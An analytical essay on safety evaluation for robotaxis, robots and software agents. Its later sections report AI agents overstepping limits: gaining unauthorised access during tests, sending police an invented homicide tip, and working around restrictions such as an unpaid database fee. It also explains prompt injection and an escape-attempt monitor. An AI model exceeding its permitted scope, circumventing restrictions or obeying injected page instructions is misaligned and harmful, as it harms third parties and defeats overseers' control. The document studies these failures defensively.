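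Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people had died before, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would die now, 40 of them pedestrians. Many of those pedestrians would never have chosen to ride in the cars. They also consider a car that rolls through stop signs when the junction looks clear. Even if this reduced rear-end collisions, the developer would have automated a traffic violation. The law does not let a person offset running a stop sign against years of careful driving, and it is hard to see why a company should be able to.

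One difficulty with constraints is that someone has to choose the groups. If a reviewer checks 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem worse off by luck alone. The reviewer therefore has to name the groups before looking at the data.

### A fleet that repeats one error

A hypothetical fleet shows how the two views differ. It drives 100 million miles a year and has 60 injury crashes, while human drivers would have 300 over the same distance. But it illegally passes 1% of the 20,000 stopped school buses it encounters each year, and one in 100 of those violations injures a child. That makes 200 violations and two injured children a year. Human drivers would illegally pass 0.2% of the buses and, at the same injury rate per violation, injure an average of 0.4 children a year.

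The fleet is far better than human drivers when judged by total injuries. But it fails Koopman and Widen's constraints because it shifts risk onto children, breaks the law and repeats a known error.

The company could keep its cars away from school buses until it has a fix, which would cut its miles by 5%. If people drove those miles instead, they would have about 15 injury crashes a year, compared with about five for the robotaxis, including the two involving children. The restriction would then cause about ten extra injury crashes a year, so someone who counts only total injuries should oppose it.

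That result is weaker than it looks. Some passengers would take a bus or stay at home, which lowers the figure of ten. Hitting a child on foot is also likely to do more harm than the average injury crash, so counting crashes equally understates the harm the restriction prevents. And if the repair takes two months, the restriction causes fewer than two extra crashes in total.

The stronger reason to restrict the fleet is that otherwise, with a margin of 240 crashes, the company could add 100 more errors of this size and still crash less than human drivers. Comparison with human drivers can show that a service is worth having, but it gives the company no reason to fix anything until the whole margin is gone. Koopman and Widen's constraints give it a reason sooner, so they seem the better rule for known errors that a company can repair or avoid. They are less convincing when nobody can remove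 the extra risk to one group without causing much more harm to others.

Regulators already tend to favour constraints. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA looks for patterns of incidents and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's overall record. In July 2026, the agency responded to such a pattern by demanding that developers keep their vehicles from blocking emergency vehicles. Britain's draft principles call for avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

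### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. No disaster on that scale has happened in British waters since, but none had happened there before Piper Alpha either. Companies also changed their equipment and management in the same years, so nobody can isolate the effect of the safety cases.

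The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Its contractors had recently produced a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 public review found that they had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

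Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format encourages bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

Defenders of safety cases reply that this search can be part of the case. In a method called eliminative argumentation, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, engineers list every reason they can find to doubt a claim and then try to rule each one out. If they list ten reasons to doubt that the cars obey paddles and can rule out seven, the case shows the three that remain. This is an improvement, but the list still omits any doubts the engineers haven't thought of.

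The other reply is independent review. UL 4600 calls for it, though the reviewer may work for the same company. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser too, who approved the work without checking it properly, so formal independence does not guarantee a proper review. A company could test its reviewers by planting known flaws in a draft, such as a test result that does not match its claim. If they find 12 of 20, they probably miss at least 40% of the real flaws, since planted ones tend to be easier to spot.

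### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer has limited time and knows less about the system than its developers do, so the most useful questions are ones where a bad answer is easy to recognise.

| Question | Answer that should stop the release |
|---|---|
| What measurement would show that the main claim is false? | Nobody can name one |
| When did you set the limit on acceptable risk? | After seeing the results |
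| Does the crash record come from this software, in places like this one? | No, and no argument connects them |
| Which recent field events were missing from the hazard list? | Nobody has compared the two |
| Why do you think unlisted hazards are rare enough? | "We have not seen any" |
| Does any group face more risk than it would from human drivers? | Nobody has checked, or one does and there is no plan to reduce the risk |
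| Is any known dangerous error still occurring? | Yes, and the cars still drive where it occurs |
| What does a car do if no remote helper answers? | It waits in the road for as long as it takes |
| Who tried to prove the case wrong, and what did they find? | Nobody tried, or they found nothing at all |
| Who can stop the fleet tonight, and on what evidence? | Nobody can without calling a meeting |

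## Applying the methods to robots and software agents

A delivery robot on a pavement and a software agent on the internet also work in open environments, so their developers can follow the same sequence of setting limits, analysing hazards, measuring, testing and monitoring. A software agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, using websites and sending messages. Developers have to redefine what they measure, because miles and crashes don't apply to a program that fills in forms.

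| | Delivery robot | Humanoid at work | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Hours within reach of people | Hours within reach of people | Tasks, and actions that nobody can undo |
| Example of a hazard | It blocks a narrow pavement | It stands where it could fall on someone | It can submit forms or delete files |
| Safe state | Stopped at the edge of the pavement | Kneeling or sitting, with empty hands | Stopped, with no action half finished |
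| Human benchmark | A courier on foot, on a bike or in a van | A worker doing the same job | An employee with the same access |

### Robots on pavements

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots runs for 10,000 hours a month, spends 1,000 of those hours within 2 metres of a person, and bumps into two people. The company then moves the fleet to a busier district, where the robots are within 2 metres of someone half the time. At one collision per 500 hours near people, the company should expect ten collisions a month, not the two it would have predicted from the rate per operating hour.

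A collision with a pavement robot is much less dangerous than one with a car. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has about 56 joules of kinetic energy, and a two-tonne car at 35 mph has more than 4,000 times as much. Stopping is therefore usually a good response, but a robot that stops in the middle of a narrow pavement can force a wheelchair user into the road.

The human benchmark is harder to find for delivery robots than for robotaxis, because few people tell the police when a courier bumps into them. The right benchmark also depends on what the robot replaces. If it replaces a van, the benchmark should include the van's crashes, and the robot will probably look much safer than it would compared with a courier on foot.

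### What a 96% success rate measures

A humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, as Parada announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed and placed them in matching containers, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

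Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could be from about 80% to 99.9%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

The setting was also well prepared. The robot's maker, Apptronik, credited much of the performance to a few weeks of extra training, according to 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that, on other tasks, the same model had a success rate of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for moving a hanging cup to a table and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

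Even a precise success rate would not measure harm. Suppose the robot handles 1,000 brackets a day and fails with 40. If one failure in 10,000 injures a worker, there will be an injury every 250 days on average. If one failure in a million does, the average will be one every 25,000 days. The success rate is 96% in both cases. The robot could also injure someone during a successful attempt, for example by hitting a passing worker with its elbow as it reaches for a bracket.

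The developer therefore needs to count contacts with people separately, including near misses. A few hundred trials are far too few to show that injuries are rare. By the failure-free bound, 500 trials without an injury rule out only rates above about 0.6% per trial, and a rate of 0.6% would mean six injuries a day.

European law will not fill this gap on its own. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) point out that its specific wording on machine learning covers only systems that keep learning after sale. That wording does not cover a system that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes, although the general duty to consider foreseeable risks still applies. Wolny and colleagues also found that safety cases are rare in machinery manufacturing,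 so a company that wants humanoid robots to work alongside people may have to borrow from the car industry's standards.

### Why a balancing robot cannot simply switch off

Cutting the power is the standard emergency response for an industrial robot bolted to the floor. A humanoid on two legs would fall, because it stays up only while its motors keep correcting its posture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page describes the model as dynamically balancing the robot's centre of gravity.

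It falls quickly, too. If we treat the robot as a rigid pole with its centre of gravity 1 metre above the floor, the time for a lean of 1 degree to grow to 30 degrees is about

√(1 ÷ 9.8) × 4.1 ≈ 1.3 seconds

A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of gravity drops by 0.9 metres releases about 600 joules, roughly 11 times the energy of the moving delivery robot. In STPA terms, cutting the power is an unsafe control action when the robot is standing next to someone, because the robot could fall on them.

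In a better emergency stop, the robot freezes its arms, keeps balancing, lowers itself to its knees and only then cuts the power. This takes several seconds, which is a long time for someone whose hand is caught in a joint, so the arms also need a way to release their grip immediately.

A staged stop also relies on the balancing software, which may be the part that has failed. The other options are an independent backup controller, an overhead tether, or a rule that people stay further away than the robot is tall. A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids the problem, and legs seem to add little when the job is sorting brackets on a flat factory floor.

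### Counting exposure for software agents

Hours are a poor measure of exposure for software agents because a company can run thousands of copies at once, and each may take many actions a minute. Tasks are a better measure, but the failure rate still depends heavily on which tasks someone counts.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which are records of a model's work. The rate was one incident per 120 million transcripts, or one per 2.3 million counting only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed enough signs of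 internet access for a closer review.

Neither figure helps much in predicting the next incident. All four incidents came from misconfigured tests that one outside partner had built, so the number of runs in those tests would be the most informative measure of exposure. The incident count also depends on which transcripts were searched. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained one of the four incidents.

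The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a different test with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Anyone relying on a rate of one in 120 million would have greatly underestimated this risk.

### Reliability over many steps

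A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If every step must succeed and errors are independent, the chance of finishing is

(reliability per step)^(number of steps)

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes a 100-step task 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time. To finish 99% of such tasks, it must be 0.99^(1/100) ≈ 99.99% reliable at each step, or make one error in 10,000 steps instead of one in 100.

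This is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice a mistake and try again. The table assumes that each step is 99% reliable and that the agent retries once after each mistake it notices.

| Share of errors the agent notices | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% |
| All | 99% |

An agent that notices every error therefore does as well as one that makes a hundredth as many errors but notices none. But the table assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as any other attempt, which is often false.

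*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about repeated attempts. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. For an average of 86% of the groups, those five models answered all four variants correctly on each of four tries, 16 answers in total.

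The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of the groups. It did so in 92%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. This made the model more consistent, but it also meant that retrying rarely helped. Given four tries at a question, it got at least one right 97.9% of the time, a gain of only 0.1 percentage points. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the three extra tries raised the figure from 68.7% to 83.6%.

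An agent can also recover by reading an error message or switching to another method. Kelly and colleagues did not test this, because they allowed no tools and only one turn per question. They chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

The questions were harder for people than "easy" suggests. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the top five models' scores on the full set. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models were poor at counting objects and reading text in pictures. This difference is another reason to have a person, rather than a second model, check an agent that works from screenshots.

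Some steps, such as sending a payment, can't be undone. If five of the 100 steps are like this and the agent gets each right 99% of the time, about 5% of tasks will include an irreversible error, however well the agent recovers from other errors. It makes sense to count these steps separately and to put the strictest checks just before them.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had given it the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of those pages had a tip form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several incidents, including this one. The details below come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)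 and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

| Part of the analysis | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent could submit forms on live websites, where people might act on false information |
| Trigger | A random page had a police tip form, and the instructions did not rule out submitting forms |
| Detection | Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days later |
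| Containment | The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators; Anthropic later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations |

The spam filter prevented the harm, and Anthropic had no control over it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The instructions prohibited the model from logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Careful people could disagree about whether an invented murder tip is destructive, so the specification seems to have a gap. Adding "do not submit forms" would close it, but the model will encounter other actions on the internet that nobody thought to ban. A short list of permitted actions is safer than a long list of forbidden ones, although it blocks some useful work.

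Most of the other incidents had a different cause, which Anthropic calls "persistence". When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case it queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic says the incidents had minimal real-world impact, and that it has built tools that blocked all of them in tests. Those test results are weak evidence that the tools would block new incidents, because engineers built them after seeing the original ones.

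Stopping a software agent usually does less harm than stopping a car. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When the monitor flags an attempt, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm leaves one test unfinished, so engineers can set a much more sensitive threshold than they could for a car in traffic.

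An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records could leave some of them deleted from the old database and missing from the new one. The usual remedy is to work on a copy and replace the original only when the move is complete. Whoever stops the agent also has to stop any other programs it has started and cancel its passwords.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

Someone can write a web page to make an agent misbehave. In a prompt injection, the page contains instructions for the agent to ignore its original ones and do something else. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, training does not fully prevent this.

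Such attacks undermine the statistical bounds, which, as DNV points out, hold only if the assumed distribution of operating conditions is right. Suppose an agent reads a million ordinary pages without a failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is then about three per million pages. If one sentence would make the agent send out private files, and that sentence appears on one page in a billion, the bound is correct. But if an attacker discovers the sentence and puts it on every page the agent visits, the same agent could fail on every visit despite its clean record.

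More testing with realistic pages would not have helped much, because an attacker, unlike a kangaroo on the road, can study the software and target the situations where it performs worst. Importance sampling has the same weakness, since an attacker can change the real frequencies behind its weights after the test.

Average scores on attack tests can be misleading for the same reason. Google DeepMind released a set of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous requests to robots as normal ones. According to 凤凰网科技, DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model. But if one attack in 200 works, someone who tries 600 independent attacks has about a 95% chance of finding one that does, and can then reuse it until somebody fixes the flaw.

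Operating records still have some value here. Banks estimate fraud losses from past cases even though fraudsters adapt, because attacks take effort and most customers are never targets. But such an estimate can suddenly become wrong, so developers also need protection that does not depend on how often attacks occur. An agent with no access to private files cannot send them to anyone, whatever instructions it reads on a web page. If it needs the files, the developer can block it from sending anything outside the company without a person's approval.
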